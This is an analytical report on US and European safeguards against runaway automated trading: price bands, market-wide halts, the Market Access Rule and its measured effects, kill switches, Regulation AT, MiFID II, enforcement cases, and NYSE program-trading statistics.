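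| Previous closing price | S&P 500, Russell 1000 and some exchange-traded products | Other stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

If an S&P 500 stock's trades over the last five minutes averaged $50.00, nobody can trade it below $47.50 or above $52.50 (5% either way). If a large sale leaves $47.50 as the lowest price at which anyone is offering shares, the stock enters a "limit state". Trading continues if buyers take every share on offer at $47.50 within 15 seconds. Otherwise, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, may extend the pause by another five, and then reopens trading with an auction.

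Traders may still see a bid of $47.40 on their screens during the limit state, but the LULD Plan, the agreement that governs the bands, requires it to be marked to show that nobody can sell to it. For a smaller company's stock, the band would be 10%, or $45.00 to $55.00. Exchanges originally doubled the bands near the open and the close, when prices move most, but in February 2020 they stopped doubling them for the first 15 minutes of trading.

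The bands would have prevented the worst trades of the flash crash, because no share could have sold for a cent within those few minutes. If the investor's 500 shares, worth $40 each with a stop order at $36, were in an S&P 500 company, the band would at first have forbidden any sale below $38, and trading would have paused before the price could reach the stop.

But the bands restrict the speed of a fall more than its size. The band moves with the new price after each pause, so a $50 stock can fall to $47.50, then to about $45.13, then to $42.87. The first band already allows $47.50, so reaching $42.87 takes two limit states and two pauses, or at least 10 minutes and 30 seconds. People or programs may find a reason to buy in that time, but if nobody does, the decline continues.

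The 2010 pauses applied only from 9:45 each morning, 15 minutes after Knight's trouble began. After that, a stock had to move 10% within five minutes to trigger one. Knight made more than half the trades in 37 stocks that moved more than 10%, but that was over the full 45 minutes of the incident. Most of its other stocks moved too little to trigger a pause.

Price bands would not have done much better. A stock that rises steadily by 4% every five minutes stays only about 2% above its five-minute average, well inside a 5% band, yet it gains 42% in 45 minutes. A pause in one stock would also have let Knight's router keep trading the other 153. To stop the router, an exchange or broker would have had to limit Knight's orders or positions, regardless of the stock's price.

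### How the breakers have performed

The bands had a severe test on 24 August 2015, when US shares fell sharply at the opening after heavy losses in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded products.

Some ETFs traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because market makers could not tell what a fund was worth while some of those shares were paused or had not yet opened. The same pauses protected investors in the individual stocks from very bad prices.

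Late openings also affected the S&P 500 index, which determines when market-wide halts occur. An index that relies on old prices can fail to trigger a halt when share prices have fallen far enough. After that day, the index's publisher began calculating it from prices on all exchanges, according to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group, which the exchanges set up in 2020 to study the halts.

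The market-wide halts approved in 2012 were first triggered in March 2020, as the covid pandemic spread. The times and closing falls below come from the exchange's account in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021), and the lowest points come from the MWCB Working Group.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of 7% halt | Lowest point of the S&P 500 | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
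| Thursday 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| Monday 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| Wednesday 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically, stopping trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The MWCB Working Group also concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market.

In its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made the halts permanent, the SEC agreed that they had done no apparent harm but called the evidence that they calmed the market inconclusive. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with, and prices usually become less volatile after the first minutes of the day anyway. The SEC's caution seems right, since four halts in ten days of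 panic are very little to generalise from.

More than 28% of stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq also had at least one single-stock pause that month, compared with 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. But only three of the large stocks in the index had paused before the market-wide halt on 9 March, one before the halt on 18 March, and none before the other two. The whole market can therefore fall 7% without many big companies' shares reaching their bands, which is a reason to have both kinds of breaker.

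A breaker can also malfunction. On 3 June 2024 the system that distributes prices for stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange sent out faulty price bands, apparently after a software update. Trading paused in about 40 stocks. Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, worth more than $600,000 each, appeared to trade at $185.10 until the exchange cancelled the trades. As with Knight, new software had unexpected effects in a live market, but this time the software was part of the safeguard.

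New US tariffs caused a sharp fall in share prices in April 2025 but did not trigger a market-wide halt. The S&P 500 lost about 6% on 4 April. Under the 1997 rules, a fall that large in the Dow would have halted trading for at least half an hour.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

The main theoretical objection to circuit breakers is the "magnet effect". Suppose a fund needs to sell $10 million of shares today, the index is down 6.5%, and a halt will begin at 7%. If the fund waits, it may be unable to sell for 15 minutes, and prices may be lower afterwards, so it sells now. If enough funds do the same, their sales trigger the halt. A program that knows the threshold can make this decision faster.

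The two trading halts of October 1997 provide mixed evidence of a magnet effect, in which prices fall faster as they near the threshold for a halt. Before the first halt, the Dow came within seven points of the threshold at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered about 70 points, which is evidence against the effect. But after trading resumed, S&P 500 stocks fell 0.10% a minute, compared with 0.03% a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt.

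Trading costs rose too, as the average gap between buying and selling prices on actual trades widened from 12.9 cents to 18.1 cents a share. The staff of the President's Working Group thought this was consistent with a magnet effect, though they could not be sure from one event. They also noted that the fall had slowed just before the second halt.

An SEC advisory subcommittee revived the objection in 2016 and recommended raising the first threshold from 7% back to 10%. It cited evidence that selling in China had intensified as the market approached a 7% limit. China had introduced its own circuit breaker that January and dropped it within a week.

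However, the Chinese limit closed the market for the rest of the day, and the second US halt in 1997 in effect did the same. Sellers have a much stronger motive to hurry before a closure that long than before a 15-minute break. The two cases are therefore better evidence against long halts than against the present 15-minute halt at 7%.

Evidence from March 2020 is mixed on whether selling speeds up as a halt approaches. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold. But any day on which the market falls 7% has heavy selling, so some acceleration would be likely even without a halt. Researchers at the WFE, the international trade association of exchanges, used detailed records of trades and quotes and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards.

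The WFE study is the stronger evidence because it directly examined behaviour before the halts, although exchanges have an interest in defending their own safeguards. The MWCB Working Group reached the same conclusion on weaker evidence. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March and then turned back, and that on the four other days it fell further after trading resumed. This shows that prices did not settle at a 7% fall, but it doesn't rule out a magnet effect, which would appear in the minutes before a halt.

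On 16 March 2020, stock trading halted one second after the opening. Futures had already fallen 5% overnight, which was their price limit, so traders could not see how much further they would have fallen. The exchanges' task force asked the Chicago Mercantile Exchange to widen that limit to 7%, which it did that October. The CFTC had warned in 1988 that price limits hide information just when traders most need it.

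### What a pause gives back to people

Defenders of circuit breakers argue that a pause lets people reconsider decisions they had left to programs. Fifteen minutes is long enough for a risk manager to check positions, ask whether the news justifies the prices, and turn a program off. In March 2020, staff at the exchanges and regulators joined a conference call before each halt and stayed on it until trading resumed. Market makers and other firms trading for themselves generally participated more in the reopening auctions with each halt, which suggests that they had learned what to do.

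The argument is weaker for single-stock pauses. A firm that trades thousands of stocks cannot have a person review each one when hundreds pause on the same morning, so its programs have to handle most of the reopenings. The 15-second limit state gives people even less time. The halt rules also don't require anyone to approve a program before it resumes trading. A manager may use a halt to reconsider, but in October 1997 most people just waited.

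Electronic trading firms have had little reason to resist such halts. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the electronic trading firm Optiver judged that the 2020 halts had worked well and proposed extending coordinated halts to trading before the market opens. The MWCB Working Group recommended annual tests in which firms confirm that their systems can process the halt messages and then send orders as usual. Designers of trading programs now plan for halts as they do for other market conditions.

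Circuit breakers have also automated a decision that people used to make. On 20 October 1987, officials in Chicago used their own judgment to suspend futures trading. Since 1988, a formula has determined when the stock market halts, and in 1997 it triggered a halt, though regulators later thought trading should have continued. In 2020, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange still halted its futures by hand after learning of each stock market halt. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 futures and options contracts during the four delays.

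Price bands slightly limit what a program may do, because it can no longer trade at any price, as the mutual fund's program could in 2010. But they limit manual traders in the same way, so they give firms no reason to return trading decisions to people. Rule 80A restricted arbitrage programs on volatile days, but the exchange repealed it before the flash crash. The remaining circuit breakers can interrupt a program for minutes or hours, after which it may do everything it did before.

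## Did pre-trade checks and kill switches limit what firms delegated?

Price-based halts did little to stop Knight's router because they depend on how far a stock's price moves, whichever firm is trading it. Pre-trade risk checks and kill switches apply to a particular firm's orders. The most important US example is the Market Access Rule, which all five SEC commissioners voted for on 3 November 2010, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Scraps Naked Access*. It is also the only one of these controls for which researchers have closely measured the effect on fast trading.

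### Trading under a broker's name

Only registered brokers and dealers can be members of a US stock exchange, so a hedge fund that wants to trade there has to use a member's identifier. With direct market access, the fund's orders pass through the broker's systems before reaching the exchange, while sponsored access bypasses those systems. Unfiltered or "naked" access was sponsored access in which nobody checked the orders before they arrived. Some brokers accepted a customer's assurance that it had its own controls. John Jacobs of Lime Brokerage estimated in 2010 that about 30% of market activity used naked access.

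Fast trading firms liked the arrangement because every check takes time. But the broker was legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, as explained in *Market Access* by FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that announced the rule, gives an example of the danger. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

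Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, compared unfiltered access to lending a car to an unlicensed friend, as quoted in Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013). Few people in the industry openly defended the practice, and nearly all of the 47 comment letters on the SEC's proposal supported its general aim. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a 2010 paper that Knight Capital commissioned but had no editorial control over, also supported that aim. The paper argued that poorly capitalized brokers could endanger the wider system by letting electronic traders use their names without adequate real-time controls.

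### The tests an order must pass

The rule requires several automatic tests before an order reaches the exchange but doesn't prescribe their sequence. Suppose a fund's program buys a $20 stock in orders of 300 shares, worth $6,000 each. The table uses invented limits to show how a broker might test these orders.

| Test | Limit | An order it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Within 10% of the quoted price | A bid of $200 a share, from a misplaced decimal point |
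| Size | 10,000 shares | An order for 300,000 shares |
| Duplicates | 20 identical orders in one second | The 21st |
| Credit | $1 million of orders | The 167th order of $6,000 |
| Trading rules | No orders in a halted or forbidden stock | Any order during a halt |

The broker releases an order that passes every test. At the pace in the SEC's example, the duplicate test would stop the faulty program after a fiftieth of a second. If no two orders were identical, the credit test would still stop the program after a sixth of a second, when it had sent about $1 million of orders instead of $720 million.

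Duplicate orders are the hardest of these to define, because a customer may have good reason to send many identical orders. Brokers told the SEC that they might reject genuine orders. The SEC let brokers choose reasonable settings based on each customer's type and past trading.

For the credit test, some firms wanted to count only completed trades, but the SEC required brokers to count orders as customers enter them, because a fast program can run up a large exposure before the broker learns what has traded. A broker may discount orders that are unlikely to trade if it has a reasonable model for doing so. For example, if only 5% of a customer's orders usually trade, the broker might count a $6,000 order as $300. The customer could then send 3,333 orders before reaching its $1 million limit. If a fault caused all of them to trade, the customer would owe about $20 million. The SEC said brokers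 should keep checking the accuracy of such models.

A broker may also divide a customer's limit among exchanges, for example by splitting $1 million into $200,000 on each of five. It may not move an unused $200,000 from one exchange to another, because each exchange must assume that the customer has used up its limit everywhere else.

When a broker trades for itself, as Knight did, the credit limit becomes a limit on its own capital. Staff who monitor trading must also receive a report of each trade immediately, which helps them notice problems the tests missed.

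### Who controls the settings

Only the broker may raise or lower the limits. A customer can add tighter limits, but the broker can't rely on them. The broker may buy its software from another company or use an exchange's checks if the supplier is independent of the customer. One commenter suggested that a broker might buy a customer's risk system and disable the customer's control over it. The SEC rejected this because it didn't want customers designing the tools that would restrain them.

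A limited exception applies when the customer is itself a registered broker. The broker providing access can agree in writing to let that customer perform some compliance checks, such as watching for manipulation by the customer's own clients, whom it knows better. The broker providing access keeps control of the financial limits.

Every year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Some commenters wanted a compliance officer or an outside firm to certify instead, but the SEC insisted on the chief executive so that senior management would take responsibility. The requirement gives chief executives a personal reason to question the controls, but Knight's certificate showed that they may still not ask the right questions.

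Trading firms objected mainly to the delay the checks added. One commenter warned that an independent risk system "could destroy the business model" of some brokers and options traders. In Markets Media's *Market Access Rule Debated*, Adam Afshar, who ran the automated trading firm Hyde Park Global Investments, predicted a two-tier market in which brokers traded faster than their customers. Brokers also had to check their own orders, but a broker that trades for itself can build the checks into its own system and has no reason to make them slower than necessary. The rule therefore gave fast trading firms an incentive to become brokers.

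The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" but sets no numerical limits. This flexibility makes sense, because a limit that suits a small investor's broker would be useless to a market maker. But a broker could technically comply by setting limits that no order would ever reach.

### What happened when the credit checks began

Brokers had to apply the credit and capital checks from 30 November 2011. In *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021) used this date as a natural experiment, comparing behavior before and after it. They found that the checks delayed orders and forced out some strategies that depended on speed, and that trading then became cheaper for everyone else.

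The sample consisted of 40 large, 40 medium and 40 small US stocks, followed from October 2011 to January 2012. This gave 9,600 observations, each for one stock on one day. The main regression had the form

Y = a + bT + cP + controls

where Y is the outcome for a stock on a given day, such as its trading cost, a is a separate baseline for each stock, and T is a time trend. P is zero before the checks began and one afterwards, so c measures the change associated with them. The controls included the stock's price and how much it moved that day. The table gives the results for the full sample from the *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”*, with the percentage changes in the first two rows converted from logarithms.

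| Measure | Change after 30 November |
|---|---|
| Number of quotes | Down about 24% |
| Number of trades | Down about 15% |
| Trades 100 to 200 microseconds after a new best quote | Down 2.1 percentage points as a share of trades against such quotes |
| Trades more than 900 microseconds after a new best quote | Up 2.5 percentage points |
| Price impact after five seconds | Down 0.005% of the share price, about 14% of its average |
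| Effective spread | Down 0.004% of the share price, about 6% of its average |
| Realized spread | No significant change |

A microsecond is a millionth of a second. The third and fourth rows show the fastest traders slowing down, as expected with an extra check. The slowdown was larger in medium and small stocks than in large ones.

Slower orders can lower trading costs by reducing the money market makers lose to faster traders. Suppose a market maker offers to sell a share at $50.01, and index futures then jump, so that the share is worth $50.04. A fast trader who buys before the market maker can change its price gains three cents at the market maker's expense. Economists call this adverse selection. To cover such losses, market makers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, which raises costs for slower investors.

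The checks gave market makers slightly more time to revise or cancel their quotes. A cancellation adds no exposure, so there is little reason for a credit test to delay it. The share of revisions and cancellations on Nasdaq that came within three milliseconds after a trade on another exchange rose by about 1.1 percentage points. The change was small, but price impact, which measures how far the price moves against the market maker after a trade, also fell.

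The effective spread measures how far the price an investor pays is from the middle of the quoted prices. On a $10,000 trade, it fell by about 40 cents from an average of $6.71. The realized spread, which is what the market maker keeps after the price has moved, did not change, so competition probably forced market makers to pass the whole saving on to investors.

A drop in trading at the end of the year could have other causes, and markets were unsettled in the autumn of 2011. To test for this, the researchers repeated the analysis around 30 November 2012, when no rule changed, and found no significant fall in price impact. They also compared 80 of the medium and small US stocks with 80 Canadian stocks of similar size that did not trade in the US. Daily trades in the average US stock fell by 1,059, against an average of 5,781, while those in the Canadian stocks hardly changed. The number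 of quotes fell for the US stocks and rose for the Canadian ones.

Price impact did not fall after 14 July 2011, when the rule's first provisions took effect. This suggests that the credit and capital tests mattered more than the earlier provisions, though some brokers may have changed their systems before either deadline. The estimated fall in effective spreads also differs between versions of the study. It was 9.6% in a 2013 draft cited by Themis Trading, a brokerage critical of fast trading, and about 6% in the published version.

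The 24% drop in quotes is the clearest measured case of a control shrinking some automated activity. The data cover only two months after the change, so they can't show whether the activity returned when brokers found faster ways to run the checks. The drop also doesn't mean that automation fell by 24%, since a single program can send thousands of quotes and trade on few of them. The rule made some programs too slow to be profitable, but those that stayed could still choose what to trade, when and at what price, without anyone approving their orders.

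### Who can pull a kill switch

A kill switch can stop trading by a whole firm, a single trader or one program, but it does not sell what the firm already holds. Someone can trigger it by hand, or the system can trigger it when a connection fails or when losses, positions or message counts pass a limit.

| Who holds the switch | What they know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | All its own positions and hedges | Staff may hesitate to stop a profitable business |
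| Broker or clearing firm | The trades it handles or guarantees for the client | The client may use other brokers too |
| Exchange | Orders and trades on that exchange | It can't see hedges held elsewhere |

When an exchange cuts off a firm that is also trading elsewhere, the firm can be left with an expensive unhedged position. Suppose a firm plans to buy $200 million of an exchange-traded fund in New York and sell $200 million of index futures in Chicago. If the futures sale finishes first, and the New York exchange cuts the firm off after it has bought $150 million of the fund, the firm is short by $50 million. A 2% rise in the market then costs it $1 million. The exchange could still allow orders that reduce the firm's position there, but selling the fund would increase its overall short position.

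An exchange must also decide how to measure exposure. Knight's final positions came to $6.65 billion gross (long plus short) but only $350 million net (long minus short). If both sides grew at a steady pace, a $100 million limit would have stopped Knight after about 40 seconds if applied to the gross figure, but only after about 13 minutes if applied to the net figure, by which time Knight would have lost roughly $130 million.

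Kill switches were among the remedies discussed at a Senate subcommittee hearing on computerized trading on 20 September 2012, seven weeks after Knight's loss. Before the SEC's roundtable on trading technology on 2 October, a group of exchanges, brokers and trading firms proposed that exchanges block any firm whose exposure passed a preset limit. The idea had wide support, partly because the firms would set their own limits.

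The SEC did not turn the proposal into a rule for trading firms. In November 2014 it adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and some other market operators to test their systems and report failures. The regulation did not cover brokers like Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew that plan in June 2025.

Exchanges introduced switches anyway. The New York Stock Exchange lets members limit the size and value of a single order and their total exposure for the day, but doesn't require them to. When a member reaches its daily limit, the exchange notifies it, blocks new orders, or blocks new orders and cancels existing ones, depending on the member's choice. The member or its clearing firm can also ask for a block at any time. CME offers similar tools for futures. These tools let a firm stop a program faster than Knight stopped its router,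 but they don't restrict the program until somebody uses them.

### The futures rule that never took effect

The Market Access Rule does not cover futures, which the CFTC regulates. CFTC rules adopted in 2012 require clearing brokers to screen automated orders against risk limits. After requesting comments in 2013, the CFTC went further and proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in November 2015.

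The proposal required risk controls at three levels: the trading firm, its clearing broker and the exchange. Firms would have had to test their programs, be able to cancel orders quickly, and file reports on their controls. Some firms that traded only for themselves would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time. They would also have had to keep their source code where the CFTC and the Justice Department could inspect it without a subpoena.

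The source code provision caused the most anger. A trading firm's code is often its most valuable property, and firms feared that it would leak or that a departing official would take the ideas elsewhere. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, argued that the government should need a subpoena to get the code. CFTC officials replied that they needed it to reconstruct what had gone wrong in a disruption.

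In November 2016 the CFTC published a narrower version of the rule, with Giancarlo voting against it. It reduced the levels of control from three to two and required the commission itself to approve access to source code. It limited the rule to firms trading at least 20,000 contracts a day on average, which cut the estimated number of firms covered from about 420 to about 120. The commission never adopted this version either.

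In June 2020 the CFTC voted three to two to withdraw Regulation AT. The majority, including the chairman, Heath Tarbert, thought that detailed rules would soon be out of date, and that exchanges and firms had already developed good controls. They preferred three principles for exchanges, which the CFTC adopted that December. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, must apply their own pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and must tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions.

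Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz voted against the withdrawal, objecting that the principles were vague and mostly required exchanges to keep doing what they already did. Their objection was fair, since a rule that changes nothing can't prevent a new kind of failure. But the majority was also right that a fixed list of controls can give false comfort, as it did at Knight, where reviewers had checked a list.

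The dispute was mainly about who should supervise the programs. Even the 2015 version of the CFTC's proposal would have let a program trade without a human approving each order. It would have made firms prepare more carefully before delegating, and its registration requirement might have discouraged some small firms from trading automatically. When the CFTC withdrew the proposal, it dropped both these burdens and the safeguards.

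### Europe's rules on testing and stopping programs

The European Union went further than the US on testing. Its MiFID II rules, which took effect in January 2018, require firms to test a trading program outside the live market before using it. A person chosen by senior management must authorize its release. The firm must then introduce the program cautiously, with limits such as how many products it trades and the value of its orders.

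A firm must also be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. To do this, it must know which program and which trader are responsible for each order. Its monitoring system must produce alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Alerts are a weaker safeguard than blocks, but an alert that identified the source of the orders would have helped Knight's staff.

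Like the US Market Access Rule, MiFID II bans direct electronic access without suitable controls. The main difference is that the European rules require firms to test a program before its first order, while the US rule mostly requires checks on the orders. Knight did not properly test its relocated counter or the installation, so the European approach would have addressed a cause of its loss, though it still relies on firms to test well.

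When someone must authorize a program's release, that person approves the program but not its individual trades. A bank that follows the procedure can give the program as much authority as it likes, provided the limits are suitable. The rules make delegation slower and more expensive to set up. They probably burden small firms most, because large firms can spread the cost over many programs.

### How the checks have failed since

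Enforcement cases are a useful but biased test of pre-trade checks. They show how orders got past the controls, but the thousands of mistaken orders that the controls stopped rarely become public. Most of the firms in the cases below had some form of limit.

| Firm and date of the trouble | Control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Wedbush, 2011–13 | Limits in the platforms that customers used | Wedbush did not have exclusive control of the settings |
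| Morgan Stanley, October 2012 | A $200 million daily limit on one customer | Staff raised it twice without enough investigation |
| Merrill Lynch, 2012–14 | Limits on order size | Some were far too high |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2013 | Blocks on the flow of orders to options exchanges | An employee lifted them |
| Citigroup, May 2022 | Blocks and pop-up warnings | The blocks were incomplete and the trader dismissed the warnings |

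The SEC brought the first four cases. Wedbush, which gave many trading firms access to the market, had let customers adjust controls that the rule reserved for the broker. Morgan Stanley's customer was Rochdale Securities, a small brokerage where a trader bought far more Apple stock than he was authorized to buy. Morgan Stanley's limit blocked his orders, but its staff treated the block as an obstacle to a customer's business and raised the limit, and the resulting loss ruined Rochdale.

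Merrill had pre-trade limits but set them so high that they rarely restrained any trading program. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it allowed a single order of 5 million shares, more than 60 days of trading. The SEC linked Merrill's weak controls to at least 15 sudden price falls and recoveries, and in 2016 the firm agreed to pay $12.5 million.

At Goldman, a faulty change to a trading system caused it to send about 16,000 wrongly priced options orders in less than an hour, without human approval. Automatic blocks interrupted the orders, but an employee overrode the blocks and made the error worse. Most of the trades were later cancelled or repriced, but the firm still lost about $38 million.

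Law360's *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity* described the rule's first decade as regulation by enforcement. Brokers learned what counted as a reasonable limit partly from other brokers' penalties. The problem persists. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, again gave the rule its own section, with findings from its supervision of brokers.

Citigroup's controls showed both kinds of weakness on 2 May 2022. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered the figure in the wrong field and created a basket worth $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader was able to dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all its alerts, and the other $189 billion went to a program that would sell it in pieces over the rest of the day.

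The program sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended, before he cancelled the order. Share prices fell sharply across Europe for a few minutes. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024, criticizing its slow monitoring and its lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. Such a block would hardly have restricted the bank's trading, since no trader there had a legitimate reason to sell $444 billion of shares in one order.

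Selling gradually limited the damage. The trader stopped the program after it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion. An immediate sale would have left him no time to react.

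## Did programs' share of trading fall after each disaster?

Programs' share of trading on the New York Stock Exchange did not fall after the flash crash or after Knight's loss. It is unclear whether it fell after the 1987 crash, because the exchange published nothing on program trading until August 1988. Estimates of high-frequency trading in US shares show a fall after 2009, but shrinking profits probably explain more of it than fear of another accident does. Automated trading in futures was still growing in 2018.

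### Program trading after 1987

The exchange began to publish figures on program trading because critics had blamed it for the crash. According to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Firms Made 53% of Program Trades in July* (1988), the first report put program trading at 16.9 million shares a day, or 10.1% of the exchange's volume. Some analysts had estimated that programs made up as much as 30% of volume on certain days.

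Over the following year the share rose and fell without a trend. It dropped to 8% in August 1988, and the Los Angeles Times' *Program trading amounted to 17.6 million shares* (1988) reported 12.1% for September. The share reached a high of 12.6% in December and a low of 7.6% in April 1989, and stood at 10.3% that August.

In the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Program Stock Trading Dips in August*, traders gave ordinary commercial reasons for the August 1988 dip. They said a calm market offered fewer chances to profit. An executive at Susquehanna, one of the most active firms, added that competition had cut into profits and that "some people are backing away".

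Only a rough comparison with the period before the crash is available. Index arbitrage made up more than 13% of the exchange's volume on the Wednesday before the crash. In July 1988 it made up about 65% of program trading, or 6.6% of volume. Arbitrage may have declined, but that Wednesday had heavy selling and unusual opportunities for arbitrageurs, and the two figures may have been calculated differently.

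The next sharp fall in prices came on 13 October 1989, when the Dow lost 190 points. Program trading made up one-fifth of all activity in the final hours, about twice its usual share, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Program Trading Draws Fire*. Yet one futures trader, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Program Trades Not a Big Factor* (1989), said the new restrictions made it "impossible" for program traders to be a significant part of a volatile market. The curbs of 1988 may have held that share down, but they did not keep programs out of the falling market.

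After the renewed outcry that followed, the exchange replaced its monthly reports with weekly ones, as WatersTechnology's *NYSE Now Reports Program Trades Weekly* explained.

### Why the 2005 figures look twice as high

Program trading made up 54.2% of the exchange's volume in the week of 16–20 May 2005, according to an exchange release that the news service Mondo Visione (2005) reprinted, and 25.9% in the week after the flash crash. The exchange changed how it calculated the figure between those dates, so the two percentages don't show that program trading's share halved.

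Every trade has a buyer and a seller, but volume includes its shares only once. The exchange used to add the shares programs bought to the shares they sold and divide the sum by volume, which would have given 200% if programs had been on both sides of every trade. Suppose 100 shares trade, and programs buy 29 and sell 25. The old method gives 54%, but programs did only 27% of the buying and selling, because buyers and sellers together handled 200 shares.

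In its release, the exchange explained the problem and offered other measures. Programs made 28.8% of purchases and 25.4% of sales that week, or 27.1% combined. The later reports divide program trading by total purchases plus sales. The exchange seems to have switched to this method between November 2005 and July 2006, because its reported daily volume jumped from about 1.9 billion to 3.6 billion shares while the programs' share dropped from 56.7% to 31.6%.

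The old figure misled at least one investor. *Program Trading Accounts For 56.7% of NYSE Volume*, a post on the blog Crossing Wall Street, calls the number unnerving and guesses that a *Star Wars* robot sold the investor his last stock. The chance that a program sold it to him was closer to 28%, and even then a person may have chosen the basket of stocks.

The table puts the weeks on the same footing. For the years up to 2005, the last column gives half the headline figure.

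| Week | Headline share | Share of purchases plus sales | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 September 1999 | 19.3% | 9.7% | Mondo Visione |
| 27 November–1 December 2000 | 25.9% | 13.0% | Mondo Visione |
| 27–31 August 2001 | 31.4% | 15.7% | Mondo Visione |
| 13–17 May 2002 | 31.6% | 15.8% | Mondo Visione |
| 8–12 December 2003 | 43.2% | 21.6% | Mondo Visione |
| 17–21 May 2004 | 51.0% | 25.5% | Mondo Visione |
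| 16–20 May 2005 | 54.2% | 27.1% | Mondo Visione |
| Week to 4 November 2005 | 56.7% | 28.4% | Crossing Wall Street |
| 17–21 July 2006 | 31.6% | 31.6% | Mondo Visione |
| 27–31 August 2007 | 36.5% | 36.5% | Mondo Visione |
| 5–9 May 2008 | 23.6% | 23.6% | Mondo Visione |
| 4–8 August 2008 | 21.5% | 21.5% | Mondo Visione |
| 27 April–1 May 2009 | 29.5% | 29.5% | Mondo Visione |

If the exchange counted program shares the same way in 1988 as in 1999, the first report's 10.1% becomes about 5%. On that basis, the share roughly doubled in the eleven years after the first report and nearly tripled in the next six. By 2008, two years before the flash crash, it had fallen well below its 2007 level.

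Part of that fall occurred because program trading shifted away from the exchange. The exchange's members did 60.7% of their program trading there in May 2005, but only 27.8% by the spring of 2009. Between those dates, their program trading on the exchange grew only from 816 million to 878 million shares a day, while elsewhere it rose from about 530 million to 2.3 billion. Regulation NMS, which ended the protection of the exchange's manual quotes, probably contributed to this shift.

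The definition also changed during 2008, when the minimum basket value of $1 million was removed. By 2010 the exchange was taking the figures from its own database of orders instead of reports from member firms. Small differences between distant years therefore mean little.

Index arbitrage fell from about 65% of program trading in July 1988 to 11.8% in one week of May 2005. But program trading had grown so much that index arbitrage's share of the exchange's volume, calculated by the old method, was almost the same, at 6.6% in 1988 and 6.4% in that week of 2005. Options and futures expired that week, which tends to increase arbitrage, and the figure for early November 2005 was 4.3%. Even so, traders were still using the strategy after seventeen years of curbs under Rule 80A and its informal predecessor.

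Index arbitrage collapsed only later, and by May 2010 it was 3.1% of program trading, or 0.8% of purchases and sales, although the exchange had repealed the rule in 2007. Some arbitrageurs had probably switched from baskets of shares to a single exchange-traded fund, as firms did during the flash crash. A trade in one fund doesn't count as program trading.

### Around the flash crash and Knight's loss

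The exchange kept publishing its weekly reports through both later disasters. NYSE's *Program Trading Purchases and Sales* (2010) gives programs' share of trading for the week after the flash crash. All the shares in the table are based on purchases plus sales.

| Week | Programs' share | Shares traded in programs, per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–30 April 2010 | 23.8% | 718 million | NYSE |
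| 3–7 May 2010, the week of the flash crash | 23.5% | 879 million | Mondo Visione |
| 10–14 May 2010 | 25.9% | 782 million | NYSE |
| 17–21 May 2010 | 26.7% | 981 million | Mondo Visione |
| 9–13 May 2011 | 28.2% | 509 million | NYSE |
| 23–27 July 2012, the week before Knight's loss | 27.3% | 459 million | NYSE |
| 3–7 December 2012 | 30.0% | 406 million | Mondo Visione |
| 26–30 August 2013 | 28.7% | 386 million | Mondo Visione |

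Programs' share of trading rose in the two weeks after the flash crash and was higher a year later. It was also higher four months after Knight's loss than in the week before it. Weekly figures are noisy, mainly because options and futures expire in some weeks. Mondo Visione's *Program Trading Averaged 41.4 Percent Of NYSE Volume During Dec. 13-17* (2010) reported a jump to 41.4% in the week of a quarterly expiry. A rise of two or three points is therefore weak evidence of growth. But none of these weeks shows a retreat large enough to matter, and at least one should have if such a retreat had happened.

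Comparing two weeks that each included a monthly expiry gives a similar answer. Programs' share of trading was 27.1% in the third week of May 2005 and 26.7% in the same week of 2010.

The number of shares traded in programs fell by 46% between late April 2010 and late August 2013, while all other trading on the exchange fell by 58%. Investors were trading less by every method. If they had been turning away from programs in particular, program trading should have fallen faster than the rest.

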